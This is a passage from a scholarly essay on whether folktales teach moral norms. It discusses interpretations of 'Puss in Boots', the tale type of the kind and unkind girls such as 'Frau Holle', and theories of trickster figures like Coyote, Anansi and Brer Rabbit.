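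If Jolles was right, a child can enjoy the ending without learning that lying is acceptable, because the tale is not about how people should act. His view explains the passive hero better than any of the four rules above. It also explains why Perrault had trouble finding a moral, since he was looking for advice about conduct in a story about fairness.

The theory explains the variants less well. Basile leaves the most deserving character unrewarded, and Straparola's blameless castle owner dies on the way to his wife. Jolles called stories that end against our sense of justice "anti-fairy-tales", but a theory with one category for just endings and another for unjust ones is hard to refute. He also listed "The Master Thief" among the fairy tales in Straparola's book. In the Grimms' version, it is hard to say what injustice the plot repairs, since the thief arrives rich and leaves his parents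 as poor as he found them. Above all, Jolles wrote confidently about what "we" feel but relied on his own response to the text, which doesn't show whether listeners feel the same.

### Cunning as a way to get by

The American historian Robert Darnton thought that French peasants did learn something about conduct from such tales. In a February 1984 essay in The New York Review of Books, he compared the tales with living conditions before the Revolution, when four or five of every ten children died before age ten and a bad harvest could reduce families to begging. Heroes in the tales who could wish for anything often wished for a square meal. Misfortune struck people who had done nothing to deserve it, and more than half of 35 recorded French versions of "Little Red Riding Hood" end with the wolf eating the girl. Darnton argued that since good behavior protected nobody, the tales showed the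 weak using trickery, the only weapon they had, with the moral that it is better to be a knave than a fool.

His best evidence comes from pairs of tales that share a plot. In the Grimms' version of type 570, a good-natured simpleton, Hans Dumm, wins a princess largely by following a magic helper's orders. His French counterpart, Benoît, has to guard a flock of rabbits while the king, in disguise, tries to buy one. Benoît makes the king drop his breeches and take a flogging in exchange for a rabbit, then whistles the rabbit back. When Benoît starts to tell the court about the flogging, the king gives him the princess to keep him quiet.

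Darnton qualified his slogan, writing that the tales do not advocate immorality and that the trickster exploits the social order without trying to overthrow it. He also noticed that a hero often gets his magic helper through a good deed, such as sharing food with a beggar, and then needs his wits to win the princess. This looks like a conditional norm of generosity towards beggars and cunning towards kings, but it isn't a firm one. In a French version of type 516, the hero escapes with the princess only by refusing to help a drowning beggar.

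Darnton counted Puss among the little people who outwit the big, but the tale only partly fits his argument. The two versions older than Perrault's are Italian, so its cunning isn't especially French. As Darnton pointed out, Perrault also rewrote his material for courtiers and salons. The peasants in his version are there mainly for the cat to threaten, though peasant listeners may have cheered for the cat anyway. The Grimms' "Master Thief" fits poorly with Darnton's contrast between France and Germany, since it is a German tale whose hero does everything by cunning and nothing by magic. Darnton allowed for such exceptions but didn't count them.

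The dates of Darnton's sources are a bigger problem. French folklorists have recorded about 10,000 tales, most of them between 1870 and 1914, and Darnton used them as evidence about the eighteenth century. His reasons were that some of the tellers were old and that versions from remote villages resemble each other closely. Nannette Levesque, for example, an illiterate peasant born in 1794, dictated a "Little Red Riding Hood" in 1874. He admitted that the transcripts leave out the performance and that nobody can show that a given text circulated in the same form two centuries earlier. Even so, he opened the essay with a "Little Red Riding Hood" that he presented as more or less the tale peasants told in the eighteenth century.

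According to Ziolkowski, the fairy-tale historian Ruth Bottigheimer wants scholars to work from surviving printed texts and avoid speculating about lost oral versions. By that standard, the history of "Puss in Boots" starts with Straparola's book, and any account of what peasants made of the story before folklorists arrived is guesswork. This seems too strict for stories that illiterate people evidently knew and told. Her caution does apply to Darnton's central claim, though, because a recording from the 1880s is much better evidence of an old plot than of an old attitude.

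### Hope for the meek

The psychoanalyst Bettelheim thought that fairy tales help children grow up, but he did not think "Puss in Boots" was about morality. In a passage from *The Uses of Enchantment* quoted by the blog Rarest Kind of Best (2011), he wrote that morality is not the issue in such stories, and that they give a child hope that "even the meekest can succeed in life".

The growth Bettelheim found in the tale was growth in confidence. That is a sensible reading of a story whose hero starts with less than his brothers and doesn't know what to do about it. It also resembles the verse translation of Perrault's second moral. But gaining confidence is not the same as adopting a norm, since a child can become braver without becoming more or less honest.

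Darnton accused Bettelheim of reading the tales as if they had no history. Bettelheim's interpretation of "Little Red Riding Hood" depends on the happy ending, in which a hunter cuts the girl out of the wolf, but French peasants told the tale without that ending. Darnton traced it to Jeannette Hassenpflug, a neighbour of the Grimms from a French Protestant family, who apparently borrowed it from another tale. Many children never heard the rescue scene, so it can't support an account of how the story helps every child.

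Bettelheim knew that versions differed. *The Uses of Enchantment* discusses Perrault's "Little Red Riding Hood", in which the wolf eats the girl, and its printed moral. He disapproved of Perrault's version because he thought a true fairy tale relieves a child's anxieties. But that definition excludes frightening versions, so they can never count as evidence against his view.

The criticism weakens Bettelheim's reading of "Puss in Boots" less, because the poor young man ends up rich in Straparola, Basile and Perrault alike. Basile's version is still awkward for that reading, because the meek man succeeds and then tells his wife to throw his benefactor out of the window. The plot also does not determine which character a child will identify with. The hope Bettelheim described depends on the child identifying with the miller's son, but it seems at least as likely that a child would rather be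 the cat, who wears the boots, and so admire an expert liar.

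## The Kind and the Unkind Girls: a tale type that rewards good conduct

The Grimms' "Mother Holle" also has a cheat, but she goes home covered in pitch that never comes off. The tale belongs to ATU 480, "The Kind and the Unkind Girls", which is probably the best place to start for anyone who wants to show that folktales teach good behavior. Two girls, usually sisters or stepsisters, face the same tests one after the other. The one who behaves well comes back rich, while the one who behaves badly comes back worse off than she left. Little else differs between their journeys, so listeners can easily see that the girls' conduct decided the outcome. The moral is also part of the plot. A teller who let the unkind girl win would be telling a different tale, whereas Perrault could have left the verses off "Puss in Boots" without changing the story.

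### Gold and pitch

In the 1857 text of Grimm's *Frau Holle* (1999), translated by Ashliman, a widow makes her stepdaughter sit by a well and spin until her fingers bleed. The girl drops the bloody reel into the water while washing it, and the widow orders her to fetch it. The girl jumps in and wakes in a meadow. When she later comes home rich, the widow sends her own daughter down the well to seek the same fortune.

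| Test | The stepdaughter | The widow's daughter | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves in an oven cry out that they will burn | She takes them all out | She doesn't want to get dirty | None |
| An apple tree asks for a shake | She shakes down every apple and piles them up | An apple might fall on her head | None |
| Frau Holle, an old woman with alarming teeth, wants housework done and her featherbed shaken, which makes it snow on earth | She works hard throughout | She works for one day, then slacks, then won't get up | The first girl gets kind words and meat every day, and the second loses her place |
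| Each girl leaves through a gate | She goes because she is homesick | She goes expecting gold | Gold rains on the first girl and pitch on the second |

The tests are stranger in "The Talking Eggs", a Creole tale from Louisiana that the folklorist Alcée Fortier published in 1895. Blanche gives fresh water to an old woman at a well. Later she runs away from her mother's beatings, and the old woman offers her a bed if she promises not to laugh at anything she sees. Blanche keeps quiet as they pass axes, arms, legs and heads fighting each other, and again when the old woman takes off her own head to pick out the lice. She scratches the old woman's back, covered in broken glass, until her hand bleeds. In the morning the old woman sends her to the henhouse for the eggs that say "Take me", and when Blanche breaks them on the road, diamonds, gold and dresses come out. Her sister Rose laughs at everything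 and takes the eggs that say "Don't take me". Snakes, toads and whips chase her home, and her mother drives her out.

### Propp's donor

The same exchange turns up inside many longer tales. In *Morphology of the Folktale*, Propp showed that Russian fairy tales draw on a fixed sequence of events, three of which involve a character he called the donor. The donor, often a stranger met on the road, tests the hero, the hero responds, and the right response earns a magic object or helper, without which the quest would usually fail. Arkhipova and Kozmin give a simple example in *Do we really like the kind girls and animals*. Ivan meets an ugly old lady in the forest and, unlike his brothers, treats her politely, so she gives him advice or directions. This small courtesy can decide who marries the princess. In ATU 480 the sequence fills nearly the whole story, and the gift is the fortune itself rather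 than help in winning it.

Courtesy is only one way to get the gift. In one of the successful responses Propp lists, a hero finds people quarrelling over magic objects, sends them running after an arrow and takes the objects. In another example, a Cossack trades a magic cask for an old man's magic sword, orders the sword to cut off the old man's head, and takes the cask back. The sequence shows that heroes need help from strangers, which they may earn or steal.

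### How common are such tales?

Arkhipova and Kozmin built a database of 2,200 ATU types and 141 ethnic traditions, and had experts judge which plots contained an altruistic act. They found 72 such plots, or about 3 per cent. ATU 480 was one of the two most widespread of these, with versions in 82 traditions.

The outcome of helping someone depended heavily on genre. In the fairy tales and religious tales, help led to a reward in 56 out of 57 types, but in the animal tales it ended badly for the helper in 12 out of 15. In type 43, for instance, a fox whose house of ice has melted moves in with a hare and gradually pushes him out.

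Arkhipova and Kozmin concluded that people overestimate how many folktales are about altruism because a few such tales are so popular. But popularity matters if the question is what people learned from stories. At least two of the ten most popular fairy tales are altruistic by their account, and a child was much more likely to hear one of those than a tale type that collectors recorded only twice.

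They also found slightly fewer altruistic types among the tales that distinguish northern Germanic traditions from eastern European ones, and suggested that Protestants preferred heroes who help themselves. That explanation is only a guess, because the correlation was just −0.18, which leaves about 97 per cent of the variation unexplained, and they did not measure religion separately.

The Russian anthropologist Berezkin (2022) mapped the motif worldwide in *После Проппа* ("After Propp"). He found it often in western Eurasia and sub-Saharan Africa, rarely in Siberia, and nowhere in Oceania or the New World, although Arkhipova and Kozmin mention a version from Kapingamarangi, a Micronesian atoll. Its absence from the Americas suggests that the story spread too late to cross the Bering Strait with early migrants. The tale of Blanche and Rose presumably reached Louisiana with people from Europe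 or Africa.

A version about men seems to be much older, since Berezkin found it in ancient Greece, Melanesia and the Americas. In the Greek fable of Hermes and the honest woodsman, for example, a second man throws his axe into the river on purpose, falsely claims that a gold axe is his, and ends up with neither.

### Seven hundred versions

In 2013, Robert Ross, Simon Greenhill and Quentin Atkinson used ATU 480 to measure how a story changes as it spreads. They used methods from population genetics to analyse 700 versions from 31 European populations, which they defined by language and ethnicity (Macquarie University, *Researchers look at how the transmission of a folktale illustrates connections*).

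The researchers coded each version of the tale for 393 traits, marking each one present or absent. One set of traits covered whether the tale had the king of cats, another animal or no animal (Business Insider, *Amazing Folk Tale Map Reveals The Deep Links Between Cultures*). Atkinson told Lee (2013, *Humans Swap DNA More Readily Than They Swap Stories*) that the versions also differed in whether the girls met a witch, three old men or the Virgin Mary, and in whether they met them by a river, in a cave or at the bottom of a well.

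Versions from nearby places tended to be more alike, but language and ethnicity also mattered. Two versions told 10 kilometres apart by different groups, such as French and German speakers, differed as much as two told 100 kilometres apart within one group. About 9 per cent of the variation in the tale was between groups, compared with less than 1 per cent of genetic variation in Europe. The rest was within groups, so two German tellers could still differ a good deal.

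Atkinson attributed this to conformity, meaning that people who hear an odd version ignore the oddities and tell the story as their neighbours do. This is plausible, but the figures might look similar if people heard most of their stories in their own language. Later studies of whole repertoires of tales are consistent with the 2013 result. Bortolini (2017) found that distance alone could not explain how 596 tales had spread across Eurasia. *Folktale transmission in the Arctic* covers 18 hunter-gatherer groups from Siberia to Greenland, where related languages and short distances each predicted shared stories.

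The biologist Mark Pagel, who took no part in the 2013 study, told Lee that cultural groups restrict the flow of information and so develop local traditions and norms. But Ross and Atkinson, who did work on the study, later warned in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure* (2016) that gradual change over distance can look like a set of separate groups even when there are no real barriers between them.

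For a study of norms, the main difficulty is how the versions were selected. In Scientific American's *Genes Mix Faster Than Folk Tales*, Uther said that a plot can stay the same while the characters change to suit the region. The 700 versions fit that description, but Ross and his colleagues chose them for having this plot, so the plot was bound to stay the same. If some teller had let the rude girl keep the gold, folklorists would probably have classified the story under another tale-type number. The study is therefore good evidence that the details vary from place to place, but much weaker evidence about whether the moral does. Uther also doubted the value of comparing versions without their historical context and manner of performance, which would show a teller's approval.

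### What earns the gold?

Frau Holle rewards the girl for hard work, even though the tale type is named for kindness. She tells the girl that the gold is hers because she has been so industrious, and never mentions the bread or the apples. The gold would still fall without those two scenes, though in other versions the tree repays the girl with advice. Hard work alone isn't enough, since at home the same girl spins until she bleeds and is scolded for it. Diligence is rewarded only when the employer is fair, and Frau Holle is the only fair employer in the story.

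Blanche is kind when she offers a drink of water, but after that she mostly does as she is told. Leaving the wrong eggs in the henhouse helps nobody, and scratching a back full of broken glass tests how much she will put up with. In Thompson's similar definition of the motif "Kind and unkind" (Q2), the courteous person complies with the requests of an old person or an animal, and the churlish one disregards them. He also listed type 480 under "Modest choice best" (L210), which suits versions where the girls choose between caskets. Berezkin said only that one girl behaves "correctly", which avoids the question of whether she is kind or obedient.

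Arkhipova and Kozmin proposed a less flattering answer, that the main moral is to treat spirits and magicians well so that they will help you in return. They found only two tale types in which one ordinary person helps another, and in the fairy tales nearly all the help passes between humans and supernatural beings. Their reading fits both Frau Holle, who controls the snow, and the woman who can take her head off.

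It fits Perrault's version less well. University of Colorado's *ATU 480* summarises that version as a tale in which a fairy by a well rewards the polite girl and punishes the rude one. In Perrault's text, the fairy is disguised as a poor woman when the polite girl gives her a drink, so the girl doesn't know she is helping anyone important. The lesson could then be to treat every stranger well because any of them might be important. That reason is selfish, but a village where people followed the rule would be kinder. In his moral, Perrault praises *honnêteté*, which in his day meant good manners more than truthfulness.

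Dimitrova (2023), in *Models of Altruism Correlating with the Moral Accounting, Morality Is Nurturance*, sees a conflict between two kinds of altruism. The stepmother favours her own kin, while the stepdaughter prospers by reciprocity, helping others who then help her. This explains why the kind girl so often has a stepmother, but not why she helps the oven, which she meets only once and which, in the Grimms' version, never helps her in return.

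A harder problem is that the tale can encourage children to be good for the sake of a reward. The first girl helps without knowing about the gold, while the second works for it and can't keep up the effort past the first day. Everyone who has heard the story also knows about the gold, so a child who is polite to an old woman in the hope of a reward has the same motive as the second girl.

### Pitch for life

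The punishments are far harsher than the offences. The lazy girl rudely refuses to help the bread and the apple tree and does a few days of bad housework, and the pitch sticks to her for as long as she lives. Perrault's rude girl has snakes and toads fall from her mouth whenever she speaks, and dies alone in a wood after her own mother throws her out. Propp noted that in the Russian tales characters who fail the donor's test may freeze or have strips of skin cut from their backs. No one warns the second girl or gives her another chance, and the kind sister doesn't plead for her. A listener could learn both that they should help strangers and that unhelpful people deserve whatever happens to them.

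The adults, meanwhile, go unpunished. The widow works one girl until she bleeds and spoils the other, yet she ends the story with a stepdaughter covered in gold living in her house. Blanche's mother beats her and later gets a houseful of fine things. If the plot is a guide to norms, a daughter's laziness is a serious offence but a mother's cruelty is not.

The virtues in this tale type are largely assigned to girls. The heroine cooks, cleans, makes beds, keeps quiet and doesn't complain. The Grimms introduce her as beautiful and industrious and her sister as ugly and lazy before either has done anything, which links beauty with merit from the start. Boys in fairy tales also do well by being kind, and Thompson has an entry for the compassionate youngest son (L13). But the hero of "The Magic Ring" (ATU 560), who spends his money saving a dog, a cat and a snake, gets a wishing ring that leads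 him into further adventures, while the girl in "Frau Holle" gets gold for her housework and goes home.

### What the Grimms added

Ashliman's translation presents the Grimms' first version (1812) alongside their last (1857). Both include the tests, the gold, the pitch and Frau Holle's stated reason, but much of the rest changed.

| | 1812 | 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the widow prefers the lazy girl | No reason given | Only the lazy girl is her own daughter |
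| How the good girl enters the well | She leans over too far and falls in | She jumps in, terrified, to fetch the reel as ordered |
| Frau Holle's answer when she wants to leave | She is right | Frau Holle is pleased that she longs for home |
| How the lazy girl enters the well | Her mother makes her jump | She bloodies the reel by pricking her fingers, throws it in and jumps after it |
| The homecoming | Her mother receives the golden girl well | A rooster also announces the "golden girl" and later the "dirty girl" |

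The 1857 text has more suffering, obedience and love of home than the 1812 text, and its lazy girl is shamed in public. She is also a fraud, so a researcher who coded both texts for punished deception would have to write "yes" for 1857 and "no" for 1812. The stepmother, on whom Dimitrova's reading depends, is missing from the 1812 text, where the widow is the mother of both girls.

Wilhelm Grimm edited the collection through its seven editions, but he didn't necessarily invent everything he added. The encyclopedia entry *Grimm, Jacob and Wilhelm 1785-1863; 1786-1859* notes that the brothers tended to combine different versions of a story to produce the "best" one, so the rooster or the bloody reel may have come from another teller. Combining versions still distorts the record, because the resulting text can contain more morals than any one teller put into it.

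The printed text of this tale is a reasonable guide to the central norm, which was there from the start, but a poor guide to the rest. It is hard to tell from later oral versions which details are older than the book, because the people who told tales to collectors in the late nineteenth century could have read the Grimms or heard them read aloud. A villager who described the bloody reel may have been repeating the 1857 edition.

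## Coyote, Anansi and Brer Rabbit: what trickster stories are for

A trickster is a recurring character who deceives others and breaks rules, succeeding in some stories and harming himself in others. Each girl in "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" has only one outcome, gold for one and pitch for the other. The Master Thief and Puss in Boots also belong to one plot each, but the American folklorist Barre Toelken (2003), in *The Anguish of Snails*, thought that the Navajo probably had hundreds of stories about Coyote. People who grow up with such a character see him win and lose many times, so they can't judge him by one ending.

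### A winner, a loser and one who is both

Anansi, the spider of the Akan people of Ghana, often wins. In a story that the British anthropologist R. S. Rattray published in *Akan-Ashanti Folk-Tales* (1930), Anansi wants to buy the sky god's stories. The price is a python, a leopard, some hornets and a fairy. Anansi pretends to argue with his wife about whether the python is longer than a branch, and ties it up when it lies down to be measured. He sprinkles water on the hornets, tells them it is raining and offers them a gourd to shelter in. He catches the leopard in a pit. For the fairy, he makes a sticky doll with food in its hand. She thanks the doll, gets no answer, slaps it and can't pull free. Anansi delivers the captives, none of whom had harmed him, adds his own mother to the price, and becomes the owner of every story.

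Coyote loses in a story that Toelken heard from the Navajo narrator Yellowman. Coyote wants to see as far as the birds do and begs them to swap eyes with him. They tell him he isn't a bird, but he keeps asking until they lose patience, pry out his eyes with sticks and fly away. He fills the sockets with two lumps of juniper pitch, and coyotes have had yellow eyes ever since.

Brer Rabbit does both in the best-known story about him, which the white journalist Joel Chandler Harris took from Black storytellers in Georgia and published in *Uncle Remus* (1880). Brer Fox puts a figure made of tar beside the road. Rabbit wishes it good morning, takes its silence for rudeness, loses his temper and hits it until he is stuck fast. When Fox comes to kill him, Rabbit lies that he would rather burn, hang or drown than be thrown into the briar patch. Fox wants to hurt him as badly as possible, so he throws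 him in. Rabbit escapes and calls back cheerfully that he grew up in a briar patch.

Anansi wins his stories with a sticky doll, and a similar doll nearly kills Brer Rabbit. The doll alone is therefore little evidence of whether the tellers approved of using one.

### The Winnebago cycle

The American anthropologist Paul Radin gave scholars their standard example of a trickster in *The Trickster* (1956). The book contains 49 episodes about Wakdjunkaga, the trickster of the Winnebago, or Ho-Chunk, a people of the Great Lakes region. Sam Blowsnake, a Winnebago, obtained them for Radin in 1912 from an older man.

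In the first episode, Wakdjunkaga is a chief about to lead a war party. He sleeps with a woman, which a man in his position must not do, then smashes his boat and tramples on his sacred war bundle until nobody will follow him. Later he persuades some ducks to dance with their eyes shut and wrings their necks. He leaves his anus to guard the roasting meat while he sleeps, but foxes eat the meat. He punishes his anus with a burning stick and is surprised that it hurts. He also disguises himself as a woman and marries a chief's son. Towards the end he remembers why he was sent to earth, clears obstacles from the Mississippi valley for the people who will live there, and leaves for the heavens.

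Radin concluded that Wakdjunkaga knows neither good nor evil but is responsible for both. He also thought the figure was extremely old and that each generation had found new meanings in him. Other scholars have tried to explain what people gain from telling stories about such a character.

### A bad example

The most familiar explanation is that the trickster teaches rules by breaking them. *Coyote Stories*, an introduction for schools, says that Coyote's greed and deceit often bring him pain and humiliation, and that children learn how to behave by hearing the stories again and again.

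Toelken's fieldwork provides the best evidence for this. He went to southern Utah in 1954 to look for uranium, and a Navajo family took him in when he caught pneumonia there. He listened to their stories on winter evenings. In 1956, when Yellowman told his family the story of the eyes, Toelken had no tape recorder, so he took notes on scraps of paper and wrote down how the family reacted.

| What happens in the story | What the listeners do |
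|---|---|
| Coyote trots along and sees the birds | They smile |
| He asks for their eyes | Some children laugh quietly |
| The birds answer that he isn't a bird and can't fly | Everyone laughs, including Yellowman |
| He asks twice more, and they refuse | They smile, and some laugh |
| He asks a fourth time, and the birds swear and give in | Everyone laughs for a long time |
| They pry out his eyes, and he screams | The laughter gets louder, and Yellowman joins in |
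| The birds fly away | They smile and nod |
| He stumbles about, crying | They are quiet |
| He puts pitch in his eye sockets | Several people breathe out through their noses |
| He has yellow eyes | A long silence |

According to Toelken, Navajo adults often laugh at children to correct them gently, since nobody likes to be laughed at. He noticed that listeners laughed most just before or just after Coyote did something wrong, as if to say that nobody would catch them behaving like that. They could see the wrongdoing coming because important things in these stories tend to happen four times, so by the fourth request Coyote has gone too far.

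The notes fit this reading fairly well. The listeners laugh longest when Coyote has ignored every refusal, and they stop once he is blind and crying, which would be surprising if they simply enjoyed his pain. But the loudest laugh comes when he screams, and slapstick would get a laugh there too. Coyote also misbehaves so often that almost any laugh would come "just before or just after" something he did wrong. One man's notes on one evening aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

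In *The 'Pretty Languages' of Yellowman* (1969), Toelken reported Yellowman's explanation that children who heard the stories would grow up to be good people and children who didn't would turn out bad. Yellowman later told him that the stories were about selfish human habits that harm the people who have them, not about a naughty coyote. When Toelken asked why Coyote gets yellow eyes of pitch in one story but the pitch melts in another, Yellowman replied impatiently that missionaries must have taught Toelken to question Navajo beliefs. He said the stories were reminders about health, because people bring most of their illnesses on themselves, and had nothing to do with what coyotes look like.

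Here the teller endorses a norm in their own words, which no plot summary could have shown. In the story of the eyes, Coyote suffers for insisting on something that isn't proper for a coyote. He tells no lies, so the norm isn't about honesty.

"Coyote and Skunk", discussed in *Learning to be Satisfied* (Webster 2020), contains a real deception, and it also counts against the idea that Coyote teaches honesty. Coyote plays dead so that other animals will come close, then Skunk urinates in their eyes and Coyote clubs them to death. Coyote proposes a race for the meat, since he is faster and wants all of it, but Skunk hides, lets him run past and eats the roasted animals himself. Coyote has to beg and gets the bones. Toelken and the Navajo translator Tacheeni Scott read Yellowman's version as a criticism of greed. That seems right, but Skunk is also a liar, and he gets the meat by cheating his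 own partner.

The bad-example theory also leaves out the good tricksters do. Toelken notes that Coyote is a sacred creator in many traditions and decides, for instance, which rivers will have salmon. In Asparagus Magazine's *A Mischievous Mentor Makes for Mindful Kids*, a syilx (Okanagan) writer remembers relatives dressing up as Coyote and calls Coyote a teacher and protector as well as a trickster.

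### What a written text loses

Yellowman's story of the eyes takes up about a page in print. In the National Writing Project's *Why We Are Sticking to Our Stories*, a Diné (Navajo) writer recalls that her father could take more than an hour to tell her people's version, including the warmth of the sun, the smells in the air and the thoughts of the birds. Toelken's transcript keeps the pauses and laughter, which most collectors left out. Without them, the story reads as a short and rather cruel account of why coyotes look as they do, though Yellowman said it was not that.

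The narrator does not state the moral either. Toelken connects this with a Navajo belief that language helps create reality, so talking openly about a harmful act may encourage it. Traditional tellers show the act through Coyote and let listeners work out the moral. A reader who finds no stated moral might wrongly conclude that the teller had none in mind.

Even a careful collector can miss much of what a story means. In *Beauty Behind Me; Beauty Before* (2004), Toelken described how his understanding changed over fifty years. He first took the stories for good-natured lessons for children. When he and Scott retranslated one, he found words he hadn't heard the first time and a serious moral level meant for adults. Then a medicine man, Little John Benally, explained that the stories also serve as an index to Navajo healing. In one, a monster breaks his legs and Coyote mockingly remarks that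 bones take patience to heal, which is true of real bones. Another medicine man quietly asked Toelken whom he wanted to kill, because Toelken's questions resembled the way witches talk about the stories. Toelken decided not to pursue that line of research further.

Toelken had also recorded only one side of the family. Yellowman's wife, whom he regarded as his sister, wondered aloud in 2000 why he had never wanted to hear her versions. He had kept his distance because he was afraid of seeming to pursue a Navajo woman. Because Navajo families trace descent through women, he came to think that he had spent half a century on the less important tradition. Any claim about what "the Navajo" teach with Coyote therefore rests heavily on what Yellowman told Toelken.

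Navajo narrators often end a line with *jiní*, "they say", which marks the events as coming from tradition rather than the narrator's own experience. Toelken missed it in his first translation. Webster counted *jiní* in 38 of the 88 lines of "Coyote and Skunk" as John Watchman told it to the linguist Edward Sapir in the late 1920s. Watchman also had a chipmunk dance on Coyote's body and chatter that he was dead. In a sacred story, a chipmunk makes the same sound to announce that a monster really is dead and the world is safe. Navajo listeners who knew that story would have heard a warning that old assurances can fail, but a reader with only Watchman's text would see a chipmunk making a noise. A Navajo friend told Webster that the strongest Coyote stories were quick allusions made at the right moment in conversation, not full tales, so a collection of tales would not contain them.

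### Letting off steam

Some scholars think that trickster stories give people a harmless break from the rules. The anthropologist William Bascom argued in *Four Functions of Folklore* (1954) that folklore helps maintain a society's institutions and also provides an approved outlet for the frustrations they cause. Radin similarly read the war party in the Winnebago cycle as satire and as a protest against burdensome religious duties. The audience could enjoy hearing how Wakdjunkaga trampled a war bundle without wanting to do the same.

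Rattray's account of Akan storytelling supports this view. Tellers performed after dark and began by saying that they did not really mean what they were about to say. They could then mock chiefs and even the sky god, whom people treated with respect by day. The Navajo tell Coyote stories only in winter. Such limits make sense if people regard the stories as exempt from ordinary rules.

The evidence from Rattray and Radin covers only the evening of storytelling, not what happens afterwards. To test the idea, somebody would have to find out whether people grumble less or obey more after an evening of Anansi stories. Restrictions on telling the stories also have other explanations. Yellowman's family restricted them because they thought the stories were powerful, which suggests they didn't see them as harmless jokes.

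The idea of a licensed joke also depends on people basically accepting the rule they laugh at. That may be true of a chief's subjects in an Akan village, but it is much harder to believe of enslaved people laughing at plantation rules.

### The weak against the strong

In *Black Culture and Black Consciousness* (1977), the historian Lawrence Levine examined the stories of enslaved Americans. He thought listeners enjoyed seeing Rabbit beat Fox, Wolf and Bear, but also learned how to survive. Rabbit wins by noticing that the stronger animals are greedy and vain. In the briar patch story, he can't escape Fox by force, so he takes advantage of Fox's cruelty by begging not to be thrown into the briars. Rabbit also loses when he grows careless, often to a weaker animal, as when Tortoise beats him in a race. Levine saw these defeats as a practical warning that overconfidence was dangerous for people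 with little power.

His best evidence comes from outside the tales. Enslaved people often condemned "stealing" from one another but not "taking" food from a master. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, reasoned that if he and the meat both belonged to his master, eating it only moved the master's property from one tub to another. People often claim to find conditional norms like this in folktales, and here there is testimony that people held one. It's less clear that they got it from Brer Rabbit. Hunger and injustice would probably have been enough to produce it, and the tales may have expressed a rule that their listeners already followed.

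Rabbit himself doesn't keep to the rule. In another of Harris's stories, he secretly eats the butter he shares with Fox and Possum, then smears some on the sleeping Possum. Possum, sure of his innocence, suggests that they all jump over a fire to find the thief, and he falls in and dies. The white boy listening to the story protests that Possum didn't take the butter. Uncle Remus, the old man telling it, replies that plenty of people have to suffer for other people's sins.

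Levine did not try to explain away Rabbit's cruelty. He argued that the tales were also a parody of white society, in which animals hold parties, court ladies, profess fine principles and cheat one another. On this view, listeners learn from Possum's death what the world is like and aren't meant to imitate it. This reading is plausible and matches what Uncle Remus says. But the theory can fit almost any ending if it treats Rabbit's victories over the strong as lessons and his crimes against the weak as satire.

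The texts are also a problem because former slaves may well have told these stories differently among themselves. Collectors wrote most of the stories down after emancipation, and Harris has his narrator tell them to a white child.

### A character who doesn't fit

A fourth group of writers doubts that the trickster stands for any rule. In a 1975 essay on the Winnebago cycle, *A Tolerated Margin of Mess*, the American folklorist Barbara Babcock-Abrahams argued that he matters because he straddles so many boundaries, such as those between animal and human, male and female, and creator and destroyer. By crossing them, he makes people notice that the boundaries exist and might have been drawn elsewhere. This differs from letting off steam, because listeners who have thought about a rule may want to change it.

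Lewis Hyde extended the argument in *Trickster Makes This World* (1998). One of his main examples is the Greek god Hermes, who on the day he is born steals Apollo's cattle, lies about it to Apollo and Zeus, and gains a place among the gods. Hyde thought societies grow rigid unless somebody disturbs their categories. He called tricksters amoral rather than immoral because they act as though the line between right and wrong has not been settled yet.

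This view has some support from people who told the stories. A Tübatulabal speaker in California said of Coyote that "he is bad, mean; but he is good, smart, too", and admitted not knowing how that could be. Berezkin (2010), in *Tricksters Trot to America*, quotes the remark to show that tellers are aware of the contradiction. Yellowman told Toelken, more philosophically, that if Coyote did not do all those things, they would not be possible in the world.

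An explanation based on ambiguity can fit any story, yet listeners often draw definite conclusions. Radin recorded one such conclusion from a Winnebago follower of the peyote religion, a new faith that rejected many of the old ceremonies. In an old story, Wakdjunkaga dances all evening with a crowd of people and then discovers they are reeds blowing in the wind. The convert drew a moral from this, saying that the Winnebago were just the same, dancing and making a lot of noise and accomplishing nothing.

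Toelken raises a more basic objection to all four explanations. "Trickster" is the scholars' word, and he points out that Coyote seldom tricks anyone the way Anansi does. Coyote is mostly hungry, lustful and selfish, and his plans tend to hurt him. If so, there is no reason to expect one explanation to work for both characters. The idea that tricksters serve as bad examples fits Yellowman's Coyote best. The idea that they show cunning used against the strong fits Brer Rabbit, at least when he faces Fox, but neither idea fits Anansi's victory over a harmless fairy.

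### Animals, climate and migration

Some features of tricksters have nothing to do with morals. In *Biogeographical distributions of trickster animals*, Shibasaki, Nakadai and Nakawake (2024) tested whether people choose animals that live nearby as tricksters. They compared 455 records of 16 kinds of trickster, from Berezkin's catalogue of where motifs occur around the world, with more than 93 million sightings of the real animals. To even out differences in how thoroughly people had searched each area, they divided the globe into 842 hexagons and noted only whether each animal or trickster was present in each one.

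For 14 of the 16 trickster animals, the real animal was present in more than 80 per cent of the hexagons where the trickster appeared. The exceptions were mice and rats, but real ones were recorded all around the apparent gaps, so the sightings may be incomplete. Temperature and rainfall limit where most of the real animals live, so climate indirectly limits where the tricksters appear too. People could in principle tell trickster stories about animals that don't live in their area, but they rarely do.

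We can learn little from this about the three characters here. Shibasaki and colleagues left out coyotes because the catalogue groups them with foxes and jackals. Spiders live on every continent except Antarctica, as do hares or rabbits, so their presence can't explain why only some peoples made heroes of them. A more useful result is that, for 13 of the animals, places with the same trickster were closer together than if he had appeared at random within the real animal's range. The spider was the most strongly clustered. Neighbours may have learned the stories from each other, although uneven collecting of stories could also produce clusters.

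Berezkin thinks history explains most of the pattern. Foxes and hares live side by side across much of the Old World, but in stories they mostly appear in different regions. In Africa, Berezkin found the same episodes attached to a fox or jackal in the north, a hare in the tropics and a fox or jackal again in the south-west. Some of these episodes involve predatory behavior that is natural for a jackal but very odd for a hare. He concluded that the choice of animal in a region is usually older than the adventures people now tell there.

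Many of the adventures have probably travelled a long way. In one Navajo story, Coyote throws his eyes into the air as a game and loses them in a juniper. Berezkin mapped this motif across western North America and found parallels in western Siberia. The ducks who dance with their eyes shut, however, occur only in North America. Berezkin also suggests that peoples near the Bering Strait were the first to merge trickster and creator. *Genes and Myths* adds biological evidence for such journeys. Siberian and American populations in which a certain maternal lineage is common also tend to have more of the Raven stories.

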